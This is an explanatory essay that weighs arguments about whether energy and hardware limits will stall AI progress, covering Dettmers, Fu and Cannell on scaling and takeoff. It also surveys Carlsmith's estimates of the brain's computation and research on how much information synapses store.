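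The paper also concedes that leaving out biological detail might improve efficiency a thousandfold, but says this would reduce the problem without solving it. A thousandth of 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts is 9.7 × 10¹¹ watts, slightly less than the American capacity the paper uses for comparison. With the division corrected, it is a fifth of that capacity. This would still be an enormous amount of power, but it is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that any reasonable assumptions give a figure orders of magnitude beyond a large industrial nation.

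Sandberg had answered an argument of this type in 2016. Krauss had estimated that a computer matching the brain would need 10 terawatts, which left it 40 doublings in efficiency behind the brain, a gap he expected to take about 120 years to close. Sandberg calculated how much computation this estimate implied for the brain. At 25 billionths of a joule per operation, his figure for the average computer of the time, 10 terawatts would support 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second. At the billionth of a joule he gave for graphics chips, it would allow 10²². Both are above most estimates for the brain. They also fit badly with what computers could already do. Graphics chips were transcribing speech fairly well, and although speech may be a small part of what a brain does, a hundred-billionth is implausibly small.

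His main objection was that few if any AI developers think they have to keep present architectures. Building chips for a particular kind of computation or using a simpler model of the neuron can each save one or two orders of magnitude. He also cited a doubling time of 1.57 years for efficiency, half of what Krauss assumed, which would cut the 120 years to 63. More generally, he warned that you can get any answer you want by assuming some number of operations for the brain and then working out the energy, and the table above supports this.

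Stiefel and Coggan claim that superintelligence is impossible on present hardware, though not in principle. They think it would take something closer to biology, perhaps large organic molecules arranged to compute at several scales as cells do. They are right about detailed brain simulation, which at Blue Brain's level of detail would strain a whole country's power supply even on 2026 chips. This is a good reason not to expect detailed brain emulation soon, but it doesn't give much reason to expect other kinds of AI to stall.

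### Moving data and the end of cheap scaling

Dettmers's argument is harder to dismiss because it doesn't rely on comparisons with simulated brains. He works at the Allen Institute for AI and is known for methods of storing a model's weights in fewer bits, so he knows the hardware well. He complains that people who write about superintelligence treat computing as abstract and always growing, when it is a physical process that takes up space.

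A computer has to bring pieces of information together and then combine them. Smaller transistors have made combining information much more efficient, but they have done much less for moving it. Larger memories on a chip are slower than smaller ones built with the same technology because they sit further from the arithmetic units. Designers have therefore given memory more and more of the chip, and the arithmetic units now take up only a tiny part of it. According to Dettmers, a chip that did 10¹⁹ FLOP/s would be easy to make but useless, because no memory could supply it with data fast enough.

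He says, without deriving it, that the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance, whereas Cannell says that a wire's energy use grows only in proportion to its length. The argument doesn't depend on the square, because under either rule a larger machine uses more of its time and energy to move data.

Dettmers next claims that, in general, linear progress needs exponential resources. Suppose each extra point on a test takes ten times as much computing as the one before. The third extra point then takes a thousand times as much as the latest one did. If chips become ten times cheaper while a company works on each point, every point costs the same, and progress looks easy. Dettmers thinks this is what happened until recently. Once chips stop getting cheaper, the third point costs a thousand times today's budget.

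He thinks the graphics chips used for AI reached their best performance for the price around 2018, and that manufacturers have since relied on improvements that can each be made only once. They added units built specially for multiplying matrices, faster memory stacked close to the processor, and hardware for copying data efficiently. They also went from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit and then 4-bit ones. A chip can move about twice as many numbers each time their length halves, but four bits leave little room for further halving. His own research on number formats suggests that further changes will only trade memory against speed. He expects the remaining gains, from better engineering of whole racks and data centres, to run out in 2026 or 2027.

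He concluded from this in December 2025 that "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling" remained. He argues that a very capable AI wouldn't get around the problem, because it would face the same diminishing returns as human engineers. It couldn't do much to speed up the testing and manufacture of new memory chips, and he thinks the transformer, the architecture of today's language models, is already close to the physical optimum. So he expects even a superintelligent system to fill gaps in what AI can do without advancing the frontier much.

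Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level programs for AI chips at the company Together AI, published a reply the same month. According to a summary in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu thinks the industry is wasting most of its hardware capacity. Leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and chips running finished models often use less than 10%. He also calls current models "a lagging indicator", because developers trained them on older hardware and the results from clusters of 100,000 or more new chips were not yet visible.

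Fu was right about the lag. Nine months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which was trained on such a cluster. His point about waste is weaker. Raising chip utilization from 20% to 100% would give a fivefold gain, and no real training run reaches 100%. Chips also sit idle partly because they are waiting for data, which is the problem Dettmers identifies. Fu's figures show room for improvement, but a fivefold gain would cover less than one of the tenfold steps in the example above.

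There may be more room to improve efficiency in running models than in training them. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, report that chips' performance running one large Chinese model improved a hundredfold in 26 days. But they measured from the day of its release, before anyone had tuned the software for it. Most of the gain probably came from correcting that poor starting point, so there is little reason to expect another hundredfold gain in the following month.

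The two men debated in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), and agreed on more than the titles of their pieces suggest. Both thought AI's effect would depend on how widely people use it, and both were enthusiastic about AI agents that write code. Dettmers tells people to use agents or be left behind. He evidently expects AI to be very useful but to fall short of what others mean by AGI.

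Dettmers's position depends partly on how he defines AGI. He says it should be able to do physical work as well as office work, and he thinks data about the physical world is too expensive to collect for robots to learn it all. So OpenAI's president can believe that Astra is AGI while Dettmers denies that AGI will ever arrive, even if they agree about everything a computer can do on a screen.

His treatment of software is less consistent. He argues against superintelligence partly by saying that new ideas bring only small refinements, because most of the good ones have already been found. But he also warns companies against spending too much on data centres, saying that small Chinese developers have reached the frontier with few resources and that better research could make all that hardware a liability. That warning only makes sense if software can still improve a lot, in which case progress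 doesn't depend only on exponential spending on hardware.

### How the forecast has fared

Dettmers's two-year forecast runs to December 2027, so it is too early to call it wrong, but the evidence up to the autumn of 2026 doesn't look like the start of a plateau. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, slightly above Epoch AI's reported trend of 14 a year since September 2024. Some of the rise came before Dettmers's post, and the index doesn't show whether gains came from scaling or better methods, but a plateau from either cause should show up in it.

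The claim that chips have stopped improving also looks doubtful. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the energy efficiency of AI hardware has been improving by roughly 40% a year, doubling about every two years. He could answer that these gains come from the one-off features he lists, and that he was talking about performance for the price rather than per joule. Still, Davidson and colleagues expect another hundredfold improvement from the present kind of chip, which would take until about 2040 at 40% a year.

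His prediction that steady gains would take exponentially growing resources has held up much better. Epoch AI finds that the power needed to train leading models has been doubling every year, and that since mid-2024 the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months. Meanwhile, the index has risen by a fairly steady number of points.

AI data centres had a total capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, which is about the peak demand of New York State. If that total grew as fast as the record capacity for a single site has, it would pass the present generating capacity of the entire United States in about four and a half years. Nobody can build power stations that quickly, so some slowdown in the growth of computing before then is close to certain. People disagree about how much AI will be able to do by the time the slowdown comes.

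Dettmers doesn't estimate how much computing AGI would need, and this is the biggest gap in his argument. Rising costs rule out a level of ability only if reaching it would cost more than companies can pay. If a system that can do most intellectual work needs ten times the computing used for Astra, companies may well pay for it. If it needs a million times as much, they can't afford it. Although Dettmers uses the word "never" in one of his headings, he has shown only that scaling is getting expensive and that present chips won't make it cheap again, not that physics forbids AGI.

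### How much room is left after machines match the brain

Cannell fully expects machines to match the brain. His argument is mainly about "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

He starts from the distance between the brain and the practical limits of hardware. If the brain is a million times less energy-efficient than the best possible computer, engineers who have just matched it still have all of that improvement ahead of them. He thought that would take perhaps two decades at the usual pace of progress, and much less if AI systems did the engineering. Takeoff could then be very fast. But if the brain is already near the limits, human-level AI would arrive only near the end of Moore's law, the long trend towards smaller and cheaper transistors, and little improvement would remain to drive a sudden jump.

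Cannell argues from the physics of wires and synapses that the brain is within about an order of magnitude of the energy limit for its size, and that running slowly is a sensible way to use its small power supply. He concludes that takeoff will be slower than many people fear. He also expects human-level AI to resemble the brain because, on this view, efficient intelligence looks like a brain. He restricts the conclusion to conventional computers, which erase information as they work, and doesn't directly address how good the brain's software is.

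Even if he is right about the physics, his argument assumes that a machine must match the brain's efficiency before it can match the brain's abilities, and that assumption is weak. A company could build a machine that thinks as well as a person but uses a thousand times the power, or 20 kilowatts. With electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, it would cost $2 an hour to power, far less than a skilled worker earns. Such a machine would arrive well before engineers had run out of possible improvements, and its owner could then use it to help make the rest.

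Admittedly, conventional chips may not have many orders of magnitude left to gain. Cannell put the chips of 2021 only one or two orders of magnitude from their practical limits, and Davidson and colleagues similarly allow two for the present kind of chip. Progress has also been slower than he had in mind. A millionfold gain in two decades requires doubling every year, but at the 40% a year that Epoch AI reports, it would take about 41 years. So he is probably right that better conventional chips won't take AI quickly from the human level to something vastly greater.

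But the total amount of machine thinking can grow even if chips don't become more efficient, because companies can buy more of them. If human-level machines matched the brain's 20 watts but never improved on it, the 30 gigawatts of AI data centres that existed at the end of 2025 could run 1.5 billion of them. Energy efficiency doesn't determine whether a billion human-level thinkers would add up to something smarter than a human.

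Cannell's conclusion could also fail because of better software. Even a few of the 13 orders of magnitude of improvement that Davidson and colleagues tentatively allow for software would outweigh all the remaining gains in hardware. If Cannell is right about chips, the speed of takeoff will depend mostly on how far a learning method can improve on the brain's, which he left out of his argument.

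## How many operations per second the brain performs

A human-level machine running on 2026 chips could need anywhere from a few kilowatts to more than a terawatt of power, depending on how much computing the brain does. The most thorough attempt to estimate that amount is a survey by Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any mental task a human brain can do, given the right software, and compared several methods of estimating it.

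### Counting signals at synapses

Carlsmith gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the computing power needed to model the brain's workings. The model needs to reproduce only the signals that cells send to each other, because a process inside a cell can affect what a person does only by changing those signals.

Most of these signals are spikes arriving at synapses. Modelling them takes a number of FLOP per second equal to the number of synapses, times the spikes each one receives per second, times the FLOP for each spike.

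| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes per second at each synapse | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP for each spike at a synapse | 1 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

One FLOP per spike may be enough because a spike either arrives or doesn't, so the program only has to add the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage, without multiplying anything. The addition doesn't need to be precise, because brains are noisy. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be enough, whereas a standard FLOP uses 32 bits.

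The high figure of 100 FLOP leaves room for complications. After a spike, channels in the receiving neuron open and close over about 20 milliseconds. Rahul Sarpeshkar, who designs circuits modelled on biology, allows 40 FLOP for that response. The remaining 60 allow for other processes, such as the brain using the randomness of neurotransmitter release in some elaborate way. Carlsmith doubts that it does, but the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told him the question is open.

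Of the three inputs, the FLOP per spike affects the result most, accounting for two of the four orders of magnitude between the low and high totals. The other two inputs account for one each. Older estimates of this type range from about 10¹² to 10¹⁷, mainly because people assumed different synapse counts and firing rates. Nearly all of them used the same method, so if it is wrong, most of them would be unreliable.

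The formula also assumes that a synapse needs no computation when no spike is arriving, and this assumption matters more than any of the formula's inputs. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step, often a millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived. With millisecond steps, a synapse that receives one spike a second needs 1,000 updates a second instead of one. For 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the total is 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, even at one FLOP per update.

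Carlsmith regards updating idle synapses as an engineering problem, and some newer chips already skip multiplications by zero. That view seems right as long as nothing important happens at a synapse between spikes.

### Deciding when to fire

Simulating the neurons themselves may add substantially to the computation, even though the brain has at least 1,000 times as many synapses as neurons. A program may have to work out whether each neuron fires at every time step, and there can be a thousand or more steps in a second. The number of operations then depends on how the program models a neuron. The table is for a brain with 10¹¹ neurons.

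| Model of a neuron | FLOP per time step | Time step | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial network | 1 | 10 ms | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's simplified model | 13 | 1 ms | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model | 120 | 0.1 ms | 10¹⁷ |
| Deep network imitating a cortical neuron | 2 × 10⁷ | 1 ms | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Detailed model of a cortical neuron and its branches | 10¹⁰ (very rough) | 1 ms | 10²⁴ |

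The Hodgkin-Huxley model is a classic set of equations for the flow of ions through a neuron's membrane. The choice of neuron model changes the estimate of the brain's operations per second by up to 11 orders of magnitude, far more than any uncertainty about the number of synapses or spikes.

Carlsmith uses the first three rows as his range and thinks the Hodgkin-Huxley model already includes more than a machine would need. Part of his evidence is that simpler models can predict when neurons fire. Romain Brette and Wulfram Gerstner (2005) found that a simplified model predicted 96% of a more detailed model's spikes to within two milliseconds. Keat and colleagues (2001) predicted the spikes of cells in animals' retinas, with errors about as large as the variation in the cells' own responses when the same pattern was shown repeatedly.

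This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Many such tests used neurons in a dish, and some injected current straight into the cell body, which skips any processing by the dendrites. Nobody knows how accurate a prediction has to be, either. Carlsmith points out that someone could predict a lot about a conversation, such as its volume and when people take turns, without being able to produce one meaningful sentence.

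The few circuits whose purpose researchers understand give better evidence. In crabs and lobsters, about 30 neurons produce the rhythms that drive the stomach muscles. Models that ignore the neurons' shapes can reproduce these rhythms, and so can models with very different synapse strengths. This suggests that a machine doesn't need to copy every detail. But Eve Marder, an expert on this circuit, notes that most models can't reproduce its smooth changes between modes of operation.

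### Learning and the brain's other signals

Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per spike for learning. A simple rule that adjusts a synapse according to the activity on both sides of it takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Each step of gradient descent, the standard training method for artificial networks, takes about twice as much computation as running the network. Many changes in the brain are also slow. In adult mice, only 3 to 5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps where many synapses form, appeared or disappeared over two weeks.

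He still counts learning among his largest uncertainties, because nobody knows how the brain does it. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to him that the brain may adjust its ion channels as well as its synapses. There are far more channels than synapses, so adjusting them too would take more computation.

The brain's other signals probably add less. The brain has about as many non-neuronal cells as neurons, but each uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron. Some neurons release larger molecules that affect whole groups of cells, but it can take several hundred spikes to trigger a single release. Electric fields from active neurons shift their neighbours' voltage by less than half a millivolt, while a resting neuron needs a shift of about 15 millivolts to fire.

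Carlsmith accepts that some of these signals matter to thinking, but claims that modelling them wouldn't add much computation to an estimate that already covers spikes and learning. This claim is least certain for the direct electrical connections between neurons. A program might have to update these every millisecond, in which case they would add little computation only if they were about 1,000 times rarer than ordinary synapses. He leaves them out mainly because neuroscientists seem to treat them as minor.

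### Whether a single neuron works like a deep network

The best evidence for a much higher figure comes from David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London, who trained artificial neural networks to imitate a detailed computer model of one pyramidal neuron in the cortex. They fed random patterns of spikes to the model's synapses and trained the networks to predict the model's voltage and output spikes at each millisecond.

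In the 2020 version of the work, which Carlsmith discusses, this took a network of seven layers with 128 channels each. It accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the neuron's voltage. The version published in 2021 gives five to eight layers. The complexity came mostly from NMDA receptors, which make a neuron's response to one input depend more on its other recent inputs. When the researchers removed the receptors' effects from the neuron model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

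Carlsmith calculates that the larger network needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to simulate one neuron. For each simulated millisecond, its first layer does about 5.7 million multiplications and the other six layers do 3.4 million in total, with an addition after each multiplication. Simulating 10¹¹ neurons this way would take 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, which is 20,000 times the top of his range.

Multiplying the per-neuron figure by the number of neurons in the whole brain probably overstates the total. About 50 billion of those neurons are small granule cells in the cerebellum, which have few synapses. Counting only the cortex's 16 billion neurons gives 3 × 10²⁰ operations per second. Beniaguev and his colleagues acknowledge that a much smaller network might do the same job.

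A more basic problem is that predicting a system can take more computing than the system can do. Forecasters need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, even though a hurricane can't be used to perform a supercomputer's calculations. Beniaguev and his colleagues propose getting around this by trying to teach a real cortical neuron a task thought to need a network of this size, such as recognising handwritten digits. If the neuron learned the task, that would be strong evidence against the low estimates. Christiano told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that a single neuron could do it.

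Dario Amodei, who then advised Open Philanthropy and now runs the AI company Anthropic, suggested a reason to expect dendrites to add little computation. They branch like a tree, so each input feeds into only one branch. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs. A model without dendrites uses 1,000 FLOP to add them up and 10 more to calculate whether the neuron fires, for a total of 1,010. Now suppose ten branches each add up 100 inputs and do a 10-FLOP calculation of their own before passing the result to the cell body. Each branch adds 11 FLOP, 10 for its calculation and 1 for adding its result at the cell body, so the total is 1,120. Even with a branch for every input, the total would be only about 12 times as high as without dendrites.

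But this calculation assumes that the program processes all 1,000 inputs at every time step, while the low estimates count operations only for spikes. If each input spikes once a second, the neuron receives about one spike per millisecond, which takes one FLOP to process. If the neuron had 100 dendritic branches, updating them all every millisecond would take more than 1,000 FLOP per millisecond. Carlsmith acknowledges this and considers dendrites the largest uncertainty in how much computation firing decisions require.

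Counting a computer's low-level parts can give a misleading estimate of its capacity. The V100 chip has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors, and its clock ticks about 10⁹ times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might count one operation per transistor per tick and conclude that it did 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. It does about 10¹⁴, or 200,000 times less. Counts of synapses or ion channels could overstate the brain's capacity in the same way. Some recordings suggest that they do, since about ten variables can describe most of the activity in a local network of thousands of neurons.

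The chip example doesn't show how large the overstatement is for the brain, and a simple model can also leave out something essential. For example, neurons in an owl's hearing system respond to timing differences of less than ten microseconds, which is less than a hundredth of the one-millisecond time step that simple models usually use. On balance, the evidence favours simple models, but nobody has yet built a whole brain from them and shown that it works.

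Experts disagree partly because they start from different assumptions. Some start with a simple model that has had some success and ask for proof that it needs more detail, while others start with the full biology and want each simplification shown to be safe. Neither side can easily convince the other, because neuroscientists don't know what most circuits in the brain are for. Even full access to a circuit might not reveal its purpose. Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated 1970s microprocessor, in which they could observe and change anything, and failed to work out how it processed information.

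### Scaling up from part of the brain

Carlsmith's functional method avoids this argument about detail. It starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, then scales up the computing power needed for that job to cover the whole brain. Moravec's estimate from the retina is the best-known example. He allowed about 1,000 calculations a second for each of the million nerve fibres that carry the retina's output.

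That covers only the detection of edges and motion. The retina also anticipates where a moving object is going, responds when an expected flash does not come, and adjusts to changes in brightness. More recent models are designed to predict the spikes that the retina sends to the brain. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) modelled the salamander retina with a three-layer network, and Batty and colleagues (2017) modelled the primate retina with a network that keeps track of earlier inputs. Carlsmith estimates that these networks need 10⁷ and 10⁸ FLOP/s for each fibre.

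The brain is between 1,000 and a million times bigger than the retina, depending on whether you compare neurons, mass, energy use or synapses.

| Basis | FLOP/s for the retina | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec's edge and motion detection | 10⁹ | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Salamander network | 10¹³ | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ |
| Primate network | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁷ to 10²⁰ |

The two networks suggest that the brain does more computing than the mechanistic method does, but the figures are uncertain. The salamander network does about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s almost regardless of how many nerve fibres it predicts. Carlsmith divides this by 2,500 fibres, a number one of the researchers could imagine the network handling. Dividing by the 5 to 15 fibres in a typical experiment would make the figure per fibre about 200 times as high. He also notes that bigger networks generally predict better, so the size researchers chose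 is poor evidence of the size they needed. The retina is also unusual nervous tissue, because its signals travel mostly one way and it probably changes less with experience than the rest of the brain.

The visual cortex is more like the rest of the brain, but it is harder to say what it does. EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network, uses 10⁹ FLOP to classify a picture about as accurately as a person. People can recognise about ten images a second, so the network needs 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to match their speed.

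To get from there to the whole brain, Carlsmith guesses how much more computing the network would need to match a person at handling unfamiliar pictures and telling apart many more kinds of object. He also guesses how much of the visual cortex's work is this kind of classification. His middle guesses are 100 times as much computing and 1% of the work. The visual cortex has 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons, so classification would use 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain's capacity. If that share is equivalent to 10¹² FLOP/s, the whole brain's capacity is equivalent to 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Other guesses give results from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

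Carlsmith admits that these numbers are largely invented, and doubts whether the second has a true value. In mice, the same neurons that respond to pictures also respond to the animal's own movements, so there may be no separate share of the cortex that does the classifying. A network that finds and labels every object in a picture uses about 300 times as much computing as EfficientNet-B2, so basing the estimate on that task instead could raise it by a similar factor.

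The researcher Eric Drexler (2019) made similar comparisons and got lower figures. A speech-recognition system needed 10⁹ FLOP/s, and he assumed it did the work of at least 0.1% of the brain, which implies at most 10¹² FLOP/s for the whole brain. The comparison with a translation system gave 10¹³ FLOP/s. The weakness is again that nobody knows what share of the brain either task uses.

### Comparing communication instead of arithmetic

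The communication method starts from how fast the brain passes messages between its parts. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* measures this in traversed edges per second, a unit used for supercomputers. An edge is a link between two points in a network, and each spike that passes through a synapse counts as traversing one edge. Eight supercomputers could typically traverse about 1.9 billion edges per second for every 10¹² FLOP/s they performed. AI Impacts puts the brain at 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ edges per second, so if it had the same balance of communication and arithmetic, it would perform about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

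This method is not fully independent of the mechanistic method, because it also counts spikes passing through synapses, and its count is close to the mechanistic method's 10¹³ to 10¹⁵. It then uses the supercomputers' ratio to convert each spike into about 500 FLOP, where Carlsmith allows 1 to 100. That ratio depends on how engineers chose to build those machines, and there is no particular reason to expect a brain to share it. AI Impacts acknowledges that it hasn't investigated how similar the ratios are, and Carlsmith discusses the method only briefly, in the hope that others will develop it.

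### How much is probably enough

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do tasks as well as the human brain. He puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10%, partly because the brain's energy budget limits how much ordinary computing it can do. Both figures assume the right software, which he says may be very hard to create.

"More likely than not" allows almost a 50% chance that 10¹⁵ operations per second is too few. Carlsmith isn't a neuroscientist, and he suspects that the experts who agreed to talk to him leaned towards lower figures. Still, he writes in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), a shorter account of the same work, that he finds the case for needing less than 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second stronger than the case for needing more. One reason is that engineers can avoid the limits evolution worked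 under, so they may find ways to do the same tasks with less computation.

Some estimates are much higher. In 2015, Dettmers, who argues that AGI will never happen, estimated that the brain performs 10²¹ FLOP/s, a figure that includes possible computations in dendrites and other parts of the neuron. If that is right, building a machine that matches the brain by doing as much computing would be a vast project, and his pessimism is easier to understand. Carlsmith puts the chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s to match the brain at less than 10%.

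Sandberg and Bostrom's figures are also high, but they answer a different question. They estimated what it would take to emulate a brain. According to AI Impacts, the participants in their workshop found three levels of detail most plausible:

- **Spiking neurons:** 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, for a model of each neuron's spikes and how they affect other neurons.
- **Electrical activity within cells:** 10²² FLOP/s, for a model that also follows the currents through each neuron's membrane and branches.
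- **Cell chemistry:** 10²⁵ FLOP/s, for a model that also tracks the concentrations of chemicals inside cells.

Even the lowest of these is ten times the top of Carlsmith's range. Much of the difference comes from counting time steps instead of spikes. Carlsmith points out that Sandberg and Bostrom's usual method gives 10¹⁹ FLOP per second for spiking neurons, not 10¹⁸, because it multiplies 10¹⁵ synapses by 1,000 steps a second and 10 FLOP per step.

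The figures for emulation and for tasks can both be right. Preserving a particular person's mind might require all the detail that makes that brain respond as it does, while a machine built to review scientific papers can leave out any detail that doesn't affect the reviews.

Large simulations give a rough check on the emulation figures. In November 2025, researchers from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions reported a detailed simulation of a whole mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. It ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku and took about half a minute to simulate each second of brain activity. Fugaku can do 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, so one simulated second took at most about 10¹⁹ FLOP.

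A human brain has about 10,000 times as many neurons as this model, so simulating one in real time by the same method could take up to 10²³ FLOP/s. That is ten times Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for electrical activity and a quarter of what the Blue Brain simulation implied. The requirement is probably lower, since large simulations seldom use a machine's full speed. The result supports the view that detailed emulation takes a great deal of computation, but we can't infer from it how much of the detail a thinking machine needs.

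### The estimates on today's machines

An Nvidia Blackwell chip does about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, and OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips. For each estimate, the table shows how many Blackwell chips would match one brain and how many brains a cluster of 100,000 could run at once.

| Estimate | FLOP/s | Chips for one brain | Brains on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
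| Mechanistic method, low end | 10¹³ | 0.004 | 25 million |
| Enough, more likely than not | 10¹⁵ | 0.4 | 250,000 |
| Mechanistic method, high end | 10¹⁷ | 40 | 2,500 |
| Emulation of spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 400 | 250 |
| Less than a 10% chance of needing more | 10²¹ | 400,000 | a quarter of one |
| Emulation of electrical activity | 10²² | 4 million | one fortieth of one |
| Emulation of cell chemistry | 10²⁵ | 4 billion | 1/40,000 of one |

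These are best cases, because chips rarely run at their full rated speed and a real machine would also need enough memory and a fast enough connection to it. But even at a tenth of their rated speed, four chips would provide 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and the cluster could meet any requirement up to about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which rules out only the very detailed models.

Sandberg and Bostrom also estimated when $1 million would buy enough computing for each level. For spiking neurons, which need 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, they estimated 2019 if supercomputers kept to their trend and 2042 if ordinary computers kept to theirs. In 2026, $1 million spent on a Blackwell data centre buys about 4.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, a little under a twentieth of what is needed, so the 2019 estimate was too optimistic.

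The computing power Carlsmith thinks is probably enough was already available in 2020, when about $100,000 could buy ten V100 chips that together did 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. But nobody had software that could do most human intellectual work on those chips. Either 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is too low, or the computing power to run such a system was never the main obstacle. Carlsmith answers that creating and training the system is a substantial further challenge.

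### Why there is no single figure

People often ask for the number of FLOP/s "equivalent" to the brain. Carlsmith thinks this could mean four different things, each with its own problems.

It could mean the fewest FLOP/s needed to do the brain's tasks by any method. This is a clear question, but studying the brain can't answer it, because the brain uses only one method and others may need far fewer FLOP/s.

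Another possible meaning is the fewest FLOP/s needed by a machine that works the same way as the brain. The answer then depends on how similar the machine has to be. One that copies only the effect of each spike might need 10¹³ FLOP/s, and one that copies the chemistry inside cells might need 10²⁵. Facts about the brain don't determine which similarities count, so someone has to decide.

A more practical version of the question is how much computing power a system would need if people built it with current training methods and engineering. This version matters most to a company, but the answer depends on the state of technology, so a better training method could change the figure even though human brains stayed the same.

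The brain has no built-in equivalent of a chip's operations per second, because nobody designed it around a basic operation. A chip's designers decide what counts as one operation and how many the chip can do each second. For the brain, an observer has to choose what to count, and counting ion channel openings gives a much larger number than counting spikes.

The estimate also depends on the task. A person who takes a minute to multiply two long numbers on paper performs a sixtieth of a FLOP/s. The same person can recognise about ten pictures in a second, and EfficientNet-B2 needs 10¹⁰ FLOP to recognise ten pictures. Measured by the operations a computer would need for the same task, the brain's rate is about 600 billion times higher for recognising pictures than for multiplication.

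## How much the brain stores and how fast information passes through it

A machine that matches the brain needs memory as well as FLOP/s, and the amount of memory required is even less certain than the amount of arithmetic. Estimates of how much a brain stores range from about an eighth of a gigabyte to hundreds of terabytes, depending on whether researchers measure synapses or test what people remember.

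### Measuring a synapse's memory by its size

Most neuroscientists think the brain stores long-term memories mainly in the strengths of its synapses. How much a synapse can store depends on how many distinct strengths it can have. If it could only be weak or strong, it would hold one bit.

Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, measured this precision from anatomy alone. Many synapses sit on dendritic spines, and a spine with a bigger head generally has a stronger synapse. Sometimes one axon forms two synapses on the same dendrite. Both receive the same spikes and belong to the same receiving neuron, so the brain should adjust them to the same strength. Any difference in their size shows how imprecise the adjustment is.

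The team used electron microscope images to reconstruct a block of rat hippocampus, a region that helps form new memories. The block measured 6 by 6 by 5 micrometres and contained 449 synapses, including ten suitable pairs. The team found seven more pairs in two other rats. The paired spines were nearly identical in volume, with a standard deviation within each pair that was typically 8.3% of the pair's average, compared with 39% for spines that shared an axon but sat on different dendrites.

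The largest spine heads had about 60 times the volume of the smallest. Bartol and colleagues calculated how many distinct sizes would fit into that range if an ideal observer had to tell neighbouring sizes apart 69% of the time, a common threshold in research on perception. With a spread of 8.3%, each size has to be about 17% bigger than the one before. About 26 such steps cover the whole range, so there are 26 sizes. Since 2 to the power 4.7 is about 26, a synapse can hold 4.7 bits. A stricter threshold of 76% gives 23 sizes and 4.5 bits.

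In *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (2024), Samavat and colleagues, including members of the group, analysed the same region with a different statistical method and revised the figure to 4.1 to 4.6 bits. Bromer and colleagues had found less in the dentate gyrus, another part of the hippocampus. In *Long-term potentiation expands information content of hippocampal dentate gyrus synapses* (2018), they reported that synapses there held 2.7 bits, or 3.7 after stimulation that strengthened some of them. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the average for a human brain, and 17 pairs of rat synapses are a small sample.

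Whether each synapse stores 2.7 or 4.7 bits affects the total less than the number of synapses, which is much less certain. At 4.7 bits each, 10¹⁴ synapses hold 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits, or 59 terabytes, and 10¹⁵ synapses hold 590 terabytes. Using 2.7 bits would lower both figures by about 43%.

### Why the brain can't use all of that capacity

These totals cover only the strength of each synapse, not which neurons it connects. Even the simplest description of a synapse in Nowinski's *On human nanoscale synaptome* (2024) includes the identities of both neurons. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits, about eight times as many as recording the strength of a synapse. Listing the receiving neuron for every synapse would therefore take 460 to 4,600 terabytes.

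The brain may use some of this wiring as memory. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* treats the growth of new synapses as a second way to store information. If a new synapse can form on any of 1,000 neurons, the choice of neuron can record about 10 bits. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* suggests that neurons store some or all long-term memories outside synapses, in the way their DNA folds, but presents this as speculation.

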